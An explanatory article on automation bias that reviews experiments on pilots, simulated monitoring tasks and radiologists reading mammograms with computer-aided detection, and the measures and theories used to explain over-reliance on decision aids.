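# Automation bias: why people follow decision-support systems into error

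## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for evidence and judgment of it. Suppose a pharmacist checks a prescription for a small child. Without software, the pharmacist would compare the dose with the child's weight and see that it is ten times too high. But the pharmacy's software has the wrong weight on record and shows no warning. The pharmacist takes the lack of a warning to mean that the dose is fine, skips the comparison and hands the medicine over.

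The software in this example is a decision-support system, a tool that gives a person a warning, score, classification or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Other examples are cockpit alarms, programs that mark suspicious spots on X-ray images, and chatbots that answer questions at work. Many of these tools improve decisions on average, which is part of the difficulty, because people have a fair reason to stop checking a tool that is usually right.

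The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, working in aviation, defined automation bias as a habit of treating a system's signals as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition in full. The definition covers two kinds of error. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it, as the pharmacist did. A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it, as would have happened if the software had proposed the excessive dose and the pharmacist had dispensed it. Avoiding a commission error requires doubting what is on the screen. Omission errors are arguably harder to avoid, because the person has to look for a problem when nothing on the screen suggests one.

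### Neighbouring terms

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate calls for. An operator who checks one reading in a thousand on a machine that fails once in fifty is complacent, whether or not a failure occurs during that shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* treats attention as central to the problem and lists overload, complexity and fatigue among the conditions that make it worse. Automation bias, by contrast, can occur in people who do check. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes experiments in which participants opened enough information to expose the system's mistake but still made the error.

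Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what a person did, not why. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, and ignorance is another. A novice who follows a wrong suggestion on a question they could not have answered themselves has over-relied, even though they had no sound judgement to abandon. Under-reliance can come from algorithm aversion, which is distrust of advice because it comes from a machine, often after the person has seen the machine err. It can also come from overconfidence, which would lead the same person to ignore a colleague's advice.

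Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires telling the two apart. A person who rejects everything catches every error the system makes but also discards all its correct answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on how to test people's work with AI, therefore argues that a test must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

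Reliance is also different from trust, though many studies use the words interchangeably. Reliance is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) start from the usual promise behind keeping a person in the process, that the person will complement the system. Whether that happens depends on the person's behaviour, and they point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Someone short of time may follow a system they distrust, and someone confident in their own skill may overrule a system they think well of.

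Anchoring is being pulled towards a value or answer seen first, even after adjusting it. Suppose a pathologist would have put the share of tumour cells in a sample at 20%, but sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 40%. The prediction has doubled the estimate, even though the pathologist did not accept it. People can also anchor on their own answers. Someone who commits to an answer before seeing any advice may cling to it, which complicates some of the experiments below.

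### Agreement, and why it proves little

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the system's. It is easy to compute from ordinary work records, but it is a poor sign of bias because a person and a system that are both usually right will usually agree. If a doctor and a system are each right in 95% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in about 90% of cases even if the doctor never sees the system's answer.

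The agreement rate also does not determine how accurate the decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a person who makes ten yes-or-no decisions and agrees seven times with a system that is right in seven of them. If the person agrees with all seven correct recommendations and overrules the three wrong ones, the score is 100%. If the person accepts all three wrong recommendations and overrules three correct ones, the score is 40%. A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and agrees at random seven times in ten, can expect 58%, which is lower than the 70% they would get by always following the system.

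A variant is the switch rate, which is how often people adopt the system's answer when their own first answer differed from it. This comes closer to measuring influence because it excludes cases where the person already agreed with the system, but it still counts good and bad changes of mind together. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that eight used agreement rates and eight used switch rates. They note that neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate.

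### Right answers turned wrong

A more direct measure counts the cases in which a person first answers correctly, then sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used it with 28 trained pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model's prediction. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share. Overall accuracy was higher with the AI, but in about 7% of all aided estimates, an expert who had been correct alone gave an incorrect answer when shown an incorrect prediction.

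The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including the many in which the prediction was right and could not have misled anyone. If only 14 cases in 100 combined a correct first answer with wrong advice, 7 in 100 would mean that the experts switched to a wrong answer in half of those cases. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because an expert who looks at the same image again after two weeks will sometimes give an estimate on the other side of 25% without any advice. A group that repeated the task unaided would show how often this happens. Counting reversals from right to wrong also doesn't measure the size of the resulting errors. Rosbach and colleagues found that reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

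One way to correct the denominator is to count only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes. When the person is right and the advice wrong, the person can keep the right answer or give it up. When the person is wrong and the advice right, the person can accept the correction or refuse it. These outcomes give two rates, the share of right answers kept and the share of corrections accepted. An ideal user would score 1 on both.

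Two experiments can report different amounts of over-reliance from identical behaviour if they define the term differently. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the advice is also wrong, and the final answer stays wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the experiments they reviewed follow an older convention that counts this case as over-reliance. The newer convention excludes it because the advice may have changed nothing.

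Measures of this kind require a first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected one before showing the advice. In much real work, the advice is on the screen from the start. Answering first may make people think harder or stick to their initial answer, so these experiments may find less bias than the same people would show at work.

### The weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

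weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The pathologist who moved from 20% to 40% after a prediction of 60% has a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it fully. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to drop the case.

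A positive weight does not prove error, because moving towards good advice is sensible. According to the literature that Rosbach and colleagues survey, a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own view, but people on average move only about 0.3 of the way. General practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved 0.54 of the way. In the pathology experiment itself, the AI prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own unaided estimate did. Whether that is too much depends on how accurate the AI and the expert each were, which the weight does not measure.

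### Two rates and one formula

For yes-or-no tasks, two conditional rates describe the result completely. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the rate at which the person follows advice that is right, and *o* the rate at which the person rejects advice that is wrong. In such a task, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. The accuracy of person and system together is then

joint accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)·o

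The first product is the share of all cases in which the person follows correct advice, and the second is the share in which the person rejects wrong advice. Schoeffer and colleagues add the same two shares. With more than two possible answers, the formula needs a correction, because the person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

Automation bias can occur even when a system improves accuracy, as in this invented example. A doctor judges 1,000 X-ray images for fractures. Without the system, the doctor is right on 800, which is the unaided baseline. The system is right on 900, so *a* is 0.9. When using the system, the doctor follows 95% of its right advice and rejects 40% of its wrong advice. Joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895.

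| Correct answers | Advice right (900 images) | Advice wrong (100 images) | All 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| System alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Doctor with system | 855 | 40 | 895 |

The doctor gains 95 correct answers overall. But on the 100 images that the system gets wrong, the doctor's correct answers fall from 80 to 40, so at least 40 patients receive a wrong reading when the same doctor working alone would have read their images correctly. An average does not show these errors, which affect different patients from the ones the system helped. The agreement rate in this example is 91.5%, but a hospital could not infer either effect from that number alone.

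Researchers can also use the two rates to diagnose what went wrong. A person can follow advice too often or too rarely overall, or can follow it about as often as its accuracy warrants but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the losses from these two sources by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The distinction matters in practice because telling staff to be more sceptical changes how often they follow advice but does not by itself help them recognise which advice is wrong.

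### What a study compares

The table contains three comparisons, and many studies make only one or two of them. Comparing the person alone with the person using the system shows whether the tool helps. Only this comparison can reveal new errors, because without the unaided baseline, a wrong answer that matches wrong advice may be one the person would have given anyway. Comparing the system alone with the person using the system shows whether the person adds anything. In the example the doctor does not, since 895 is slightly below 900. Comparing the person alone with the system alone shows which performs better.

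A medical trial shows why the third figure is useful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and gave half of the physicians access to the language model GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference well within chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so it had more to offer than the first two scores suggest, but much of that did not reach the physicians' answers. This looks more like under-reliance than automation bias, although the trial did not measure the cause, and poorly worded questions to the model could also explain it.

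### Planted errors and real ones

Experimenters usually need more wrong advice than a good system would produce. For *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) used a loan-decision model that was right in 85% of cases. A natural sample of 12 loans would have contained about two mistakes, too few to learn much from, so they chose cases to include four. An experiment with radiologists used a similar proportion, with wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 test images. Sánchez objects that this far exceeds the error rate of systems in clinical use, and concludes that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate the size of the effect in routine screening.

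To find how often advice causes errors, multiply how often the advice is wrong by how often people who would otherwise have been right follow the wrong advice. Suppose people in a laboratory would always have been right alone, but they see wrong advice in a third of cases and follow it half the time. The advice then causes an error in one case in six. If the system at their workplace is wrong in only one case in a hundred and they still follow wrong advice half the time, it causes an error in one case in 200.

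People in experiments and people at work may not follow wrong advice at the same rate. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, making people less able to catch the failures that remain. Participants who see a mistake in every third case have more reason to be wary than workers who have not seen one for months. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore overstate how often harm occurs while understating how likely a person is to miss any single error. The choice of participants adds to the uncertainty. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers and seven simulated the AI. It is hard to say which way this shifts the results, because professionals know more and have more at stake but also have other cases waiting.

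The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes automation bias as a problem that persists with new AI tools. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and report that evidence from tasks with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025. In one experiment they cite, 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they held a more favourable view of AI. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious about how much harm follows in ordinary use, because independent researchers have little access to data on real interactions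 and few studies follow users over time.

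## Pilots and automated warnings: the first experiments

Research on this problem began in control rooms and cockpits. By the early 1980s, engineers had automated much of the routine work of running chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, partly hoping to remove human error. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this could make problems with human operators worse. She pointed out that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

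People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance research going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Having operators log the readings by hand doesn't help much either, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control.

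Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the machine is doing. If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, no person can check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear what standard to use, since the plant brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

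Taking over is hard partly because skills fade without use. A once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency allows no such preparation. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

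Bainbridge's paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, and is mainly about machines that act by themselves. A decision-support system leaves the action to the person, who might therefore stay more alert. In the 1990s, a group of psychologists working with NASA tested whether people using such systems do stay more alert.

### A false engine-fire warning

*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on 25 airline pilots who flew a simulator modelled on a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The automation sometimes failed without an alert. For example, a new altitude did not load properly into the flight computer, although the pilot could see the discrepancy on other displays. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. Such misses are called omission errors.

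The simulator also gave pilots an opportunity to make a commission error by displaying a false message that an engine was on fire, without any of the other indicators that accompany a real fire. All 21 pilots who saw the message shut the engine down, although pilots had said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Afterwards, about two thirds of the 21 falsely remembered at least one other sign of fire.

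These false memories make it harder to work out what happened. A pilot may have glanced at the indicators and seen what the message led them to expect, or may never have looked and filled in the evidence later when explaining the decision. The interviews cannot show which happened, and accident investigators who depend on a pilot's recollection face the same difficulty.

The 21 shutdowns out of 21 are also weaker evidence of bias than they appear. An airliner can usually keep flying after losing one engine, but an untreated engine fire may destroy it, so some pilots may have shut the engine down as a precaution. The study had no group flying without the automation, so it does not show how many of the unannounced failures pilots would have missed anyway.

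A 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others compared pilots using an automated checklist with pilots using a traditional one. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount that the automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, three times the 25% who did so with the traditional one.

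According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors. This may be because they had spent longer with automation that worked. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the system double-checked more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect.

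### Watching gauges with and without help

In 1999 Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published an experiment with Mosier and Mark Burdick that included a baseline condition with no automated aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on the screen, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever one of four gauges entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions on what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a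 wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | no instructions given |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the students' overall score but also caused errors they would not have made alone, as in the invented example above of the doctor and the X-ray images. The students improved very little on the aid alone, which was right on 88 events, because they corrected some of its mistakes but got wrong about as many events that it had right.

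On the six silent events, Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even if it was the wrong button, whereas an ordinary event required the right one. This helps explain why the unaided students seem nearly perfect on the silent events and much less so on the rest. Skitka scored both groups by the same rule, so it does not explain the gap between their omission rates of 41% and 3%.

The commission rate has no such comparison, because people without the aid received no instructions to follow. It does show that doubts about the aid were not enough to stop people following it. The students underestimated its reliability, estimating that it announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both.

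### Steady and varying reliability

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had already shown that the pattern of a system's failures also matters. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), they had people without flight training steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine instruments and corrected faults. The participants had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. For some, the system caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%, while for others it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

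Participants with the steady system noticed about 33% of its failures, while those with the varying system noticed about 82%. People have a reason to keep checking a system that keeps changing, but once they have formed an opinion of a steady one, they can turn to something else. In a second experiment, the participants had nothing to do except watch the system, and they noticed nearly all of its failures whether it was steady or varying.

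This would be hard to turn into a remedy. Bainbridge had already considered artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because operators would stop trusting the system. A system is useful because it is right, and an airline would be unlikely to buy a less consistent one to keep its pilots alert. The failures in this experiment were also far more common than those of any real cockpit system, so the 33% is a poor guide to what pilots miss in service.

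### Four explanations

Mosier and Skitka attribute the errors to the mental shortcut in the definition quoted earlier, in which people follow the message to save themselves the effort of checking. In a 2000 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick argued that this has little to do with belief in the authority of machines. If the shortcut explains the errors, they should become more common as the evidence gets harder to reach, and most of the people who make them should have never looked at the evidence.

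Some people do check the evidence, though, so Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone follows the system without consulting readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which someone follows it despite knowing of contrary evidence. Saving effort explains the weak form well but the strong form poorly, because a person who knows of the contrary evidence has already spent the effort.

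Deference is a more plausible explanation for the strong form. People who think a computer has better judgement than they do should follow it even when the contrary evidence is in front of them, and those who think most highly of computers should do so most often. The findings differ with the task. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, an early study by Skitka's group found that belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people obeyed a recommendation that the available information contradicted. All the information in that study was easy to see, whereas participants in the 2000 paper had to stay watchful to get it, and there the link was weak. Both results would make sense if effort determines whether people look for the information and deference affects how they respond to what they find.

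General trust in the system seems to predict behaviour less well than expected. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes an experiment in which 17 US military aviators did four simulated tasks at once, with automation available for each. The aviators' stated trust, whether in technology generally or in this system, did not predict how much they used the automation. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on when their workload was high. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of trust, and the study measured how much the aviators used the automation, not whether they accepted its errors. Still, the result is consistent with the earlier finding that students obeyed the aid even though they doubted it.

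A third possibility is that people treat the system as a colleague who shares the responsibility. People often put in less effort in a group than alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. If a machine has the same effect, errors should be most common among people who feel it has taken over part of their job.

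The gauge experiment partly supports this. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). But they answered the question after the task, so students who had mostly followed the aid may have concluded from their own behavior that it was in charge. Skitka also found that students who gave a higher estimate of the aid's error rate made fewer errors themselves, but the direction of cause is again unclear. Distrust of the aid may have made them more careful, or careful checking may have shown them more of its mistakes.

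Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both partners responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, as one would expect if each partner relied on the other as well as on the aid. However, Skitka had also given the co-pilots up to 75 multiplication problems to imitate their other duties in flight, so they were often looking at something else.

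The same experiment suggests that omission and commission errors have partly different causes. One group of students learned beforehand about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with the usual training, but missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. This training can prompt someone to doubt an instruction when it appears, but it is less useful when nothing appears, since the person would have to keep it in mind throughout the task. Telling students that they must verify each instruction, or showing the word "Verify" next to it, made no significant difference.

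### Attention and other tasks

The remaining explanation is that people move their attention to other work. Someone who is steering, managing fuel and watching instruments cannot give everything full attention, so it is sensible to watch an instrument less closely if a reliable system already monitors it. This fits the second experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which the failures to notice almost disappeared when participants had no other tasks.

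In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey used attention to explain both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had until then mostly studied separately. They describe the two as overlapping results of the same process. Experience with a reliable system, together with their own disposition, makes a person inclined to rely on it. Under the pressure of other tasks, that person then checks the system less, or looks at the evidence without properly processing it. Each unchecked success strengthens the habit. When the system fails, the person makes an omission or a commission error.

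Because the account includes looking without processing, it covers people who open the relevant information and still err. This also makes it harder to refute, since almost any error can count as a lapse of attention, whether or not the person looked. Parasuraman and Manzey also point to trust. Jovchevski and colleagues quote them as describing both phenomena as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", which is hard to reconcile with the students who underrated their aid.

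Many researchers held that automation bias appears only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera (2017) tested this claim in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. They searched for studies from 1983 to 2015 in which people made errors while using automation, could have done the task by hand and could have checked whether the automation was right. Of 890 papers, 40 qualified, six of them from health care. They found that the bias also appeared in single tasks. These typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and system output that was hard to verify.

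Some automated advice is much harder to check than others. A student can check an instruction about a gauge by glancing at the gauge, but a doctor checking a computer's interpretation of a heart tracing has to read the tracing, which is the work the computer was meant to save. Even a doctor with no other task at that moment may be tempted to accept the answer. Lyell and Coiera conclude that the bias seems to depend on the mental load of the decision, and that doing several tasks at once is only one source of that load.

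Lyell and Coiera's review refutes the claim that automation bias occurs only during multitasking, since a few sound single-task experiments are enough to disprove it. Its evidence on the role of load is weaker. To show that load causes the bias, researchers would have to vary the load and see the errors change, and Lyell and Coiera report that few of the 40 studies even gave the statistical significance of the bias against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a later experiment that did vary the load, in which neither more complex tasks nor interruptions changed how often participants made automation-bias errors.

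### Is it rational not to check?

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. Checking takes time, so a person who watches several things cannot check each one often enough to catch every failure. Even an ideal monitor would rarely check a very reliable system, and would therefore miss some of its failures. Moray argued that only operators who check less often than this ideal monitor should be called complacent, so researchers have to calculate the ideal rate and measure the actual one.

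In the gauge experiment, the eight flights lasted 4,000 seconds in total, and an abnormal gauge reading returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody attended to it. To be sure of catching every gauge event without relying on the aid, a student had to look at the gauges about 400 times. Students without the aid had 78 events to find, so roughly one look in five would find one. With the aid, only four gauge events went unannounced, so about one look in a hundred would find an event the aid had missed. A student with the aid therefore had good reason to look less often, and would then have missed some events even without any bias.

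This defence works less well for the other results. If the students had moved their attention sensibly, we would expect their steering to improve, but it did not differ significantly between the groups. The defence also doesn't easily excuse the commission errors. The students knew from the instruction which gauge mattered and when, and a single glance would have exposed the mistake. A mistake had no consequences for these students, but for a pilot with an engine-fire message, checking the other indicators takes little effort compared with the harm of losing an engine.

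Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, made the kind of measurement Moray asked for. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis and compared them with the readings needed to verify it. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. The study shows under-checking by a measure other than the errors themselves, but it leaves Moray's question partly open because a reading needed to verify a diagnosis may not be worth the time it takes to check.

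In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that people mistake the label "complacency" for a cause. An investigator says that a pilot missed a warning sign because of complacency, and when asked how anyone knows the pilot was complacent, points to the missed sign. The explanation cannot be wrong, and nobody learns anything from it. The objection applies equally to "automation bias" when the term is used to explain an error after the fact. It has less force against an experiment that measures checking separately, or that compares the same events with and without an aid, because either result could have come out the other way.

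Their criticism still applies to how people use the terms after a real accident, when there is seldom a control group or a record of what the operator looked at. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence and exclude errors by people with an unreasonable workload from the concept. Lyell and Coiera, however, treat the load on the person as a likely source of the bias. An overworked operator who accepts a false alarm would count as biased for Lyell and Coiera, but as a victim of bad working conditions for Jovchevski and colleagues. An investigator would first have to find out how much checking the job allowed.

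## Radiologists reading mammograms with computer prompts

Automation bias is easier to study in breast screening than in air accidents, where investigators can seldom find out what the pilot would have done without the warning. Hospitals keep the X-ray images, called mammograms, and learn over the following years which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore have people read the same images with and without software and compare their decisions.

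A screening examination usually consists of four images, two of each breast. The reader, normally a radiologist, searches them for lumps, specks of calcium and distorted tissue, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the Swedish programme described below, readers find about one cancer per 150 to 200 examinations, so the work resembles the long periods of monitoring in which Bainbridge expected attention to fail. Many European programmes have two people read each examination, which is called double reading.

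Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom a reader recalls. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader does not recall. A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when the reader recalls a woman who does not have cancer. A reader can raise sensitivity just by recalling more women, so a fair test of the software has to count false alarms too.

### Cancers the software did not mark

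Computer-aided detection programs mark areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer. An early one, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers, but it averaged two marks per examination, nearly all on harmless tissue. Readers were supposed to examine the films as usual first, then check the marked areas for anything they had overlooked and decide for themselves whether it looked like cancer.

In a British trial, 50 professionals read 180 cases both with and without this program, and on average it made no significant difference to their sensitivity or specificity. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly,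 marked only the wrong places in 11 and placed no marks on the other 9.

Twenty readers from the trial read the new set with the program's marks and recalled only 52% of the cancers, which was lower than the researchers had expected. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same films without marks.

| Share of correct decisions | With marks | Without marks |
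|---|---|---|
| Cancers the program marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard. Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers judged from their answers that six of the 30 were probably invisible on the films. With those six excluded, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers when they used the program and 54% when they did not.

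The two groups were made up of different people and could not be randomly assigned, because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The group with marks recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers the program had marked correctly, so its members may just have been stricter about whom they recalled. That could explain part of the difference, but the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only nine for correctly marked ones. Another reader study, reported by the medical news outlet Patient Care, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Doctors identified 37.4% of unmarked cancers without the software and 30.1% with it, while their results on marked cancers hardly changed.

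Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could cause an omission error. A reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly. Or the reader may notice a doubtful spot, see that the program has not marked it, and decide it is harmless. In the second case the reader is using the program to classify what they have found, which its designers did not intend.

Either habit could be reasonable. When a program marks most normal films, the absence of a mark is informative, and in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, an unmarked examination is almost always normal. In each set of the earlier trial, at most about one in four unmarked cases was a cancer. In the new set, one in three was, and nobody had told the readers that the program would miss more cancers. Ten of the 20 readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards, and five of those ten thought the marks were more useful than before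 because fewer were distracting.

### Weaker and stronger readers

The British trial found no average effect, which could mean that readers ignored the marks, or that the marks helped some readers and harmed others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the trial to find out which. They scored each reader's ability as sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate when reading without marks, so someone recalling women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. They measured a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without marks.

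With the program's marks, the 44 readers with lower scores recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six best readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones with the marks. Without them, those six had found about 40% of the difficult cancers, against 29% for the others, so the drop removed their advantage. The program helped least with the difficult cancers, correctly marking only four of the 15.

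The estimates imply that, with prompts, the 44 readers made roughly 32 more correct readings of easy cancers, while the six made 13 fewer correct readings of difficult cancers. A clinic might accept that net gain, but it would probably want to know that its best readers got worse.

The result for the six readers is fragile. The researchers explored many combinations of ability and difficulty and chose the cutoffs after seeing where the effects were. People chosen for their best results on one occasion also tend to do less well on the next, even if nothing has changed. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this tendency affected their findings much, because ability scores were not significantly correlated with sensitivity. But the correlation only narrowly missed significance, and the loss is based on about 90 decisions.

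### Routine use in the United States

Widespread adoption of computer-aided detection in American clinics let researchers study its effects in ordinary practice. In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of more than 429,000 mammograms. According to Patient Care's *Computer-Aided Reading of Mammograms Crashes*, specificity fell and biopsies rose by 20% after clinics introduced the software. One would expect this if readers sometimes made commission errors, recalling women because of marks they should have dismissed.

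Many radiologists rejected the study's design and conclusions, but the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported that prominent critics shared the worry about misuse and that nobody knew how common misuse was. An obvious form of misuse would be to look at the computer's marks first and skip the full search.

Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) published a larger study eight years later, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. It compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it, by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and found no difference in sensitivity or specificity. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reported that the software was associated with more findings of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct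 that in some cases would never become dangerous.

Clinics that buy the software may differ from those that don't in both their patients and their staff. Some radiologists worked at both kinds of clinic, and comparing their own readings removes the differences between radiologists. Their sensitivity was lower with the software, according to the medical news service MDedge. The women at the two kinds of clinic could still have differed, so this evidence of harm is only suggestive. Even setting it aside, the software showed no overall benefit in more than 600,000 examinations, a poor result for a technology that was supposed to find missed cancers.

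### Wrong suggestions from a simulated AI

Newer programs use machine learning and are much more accurate. Some mark spots and also rate how suspicious the examination is, which gives the radiologist a conclusion to accept or reject. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how radiologists respond when that conclusion is wrong.

The researchers asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal through probably benign to highly suggestive of cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

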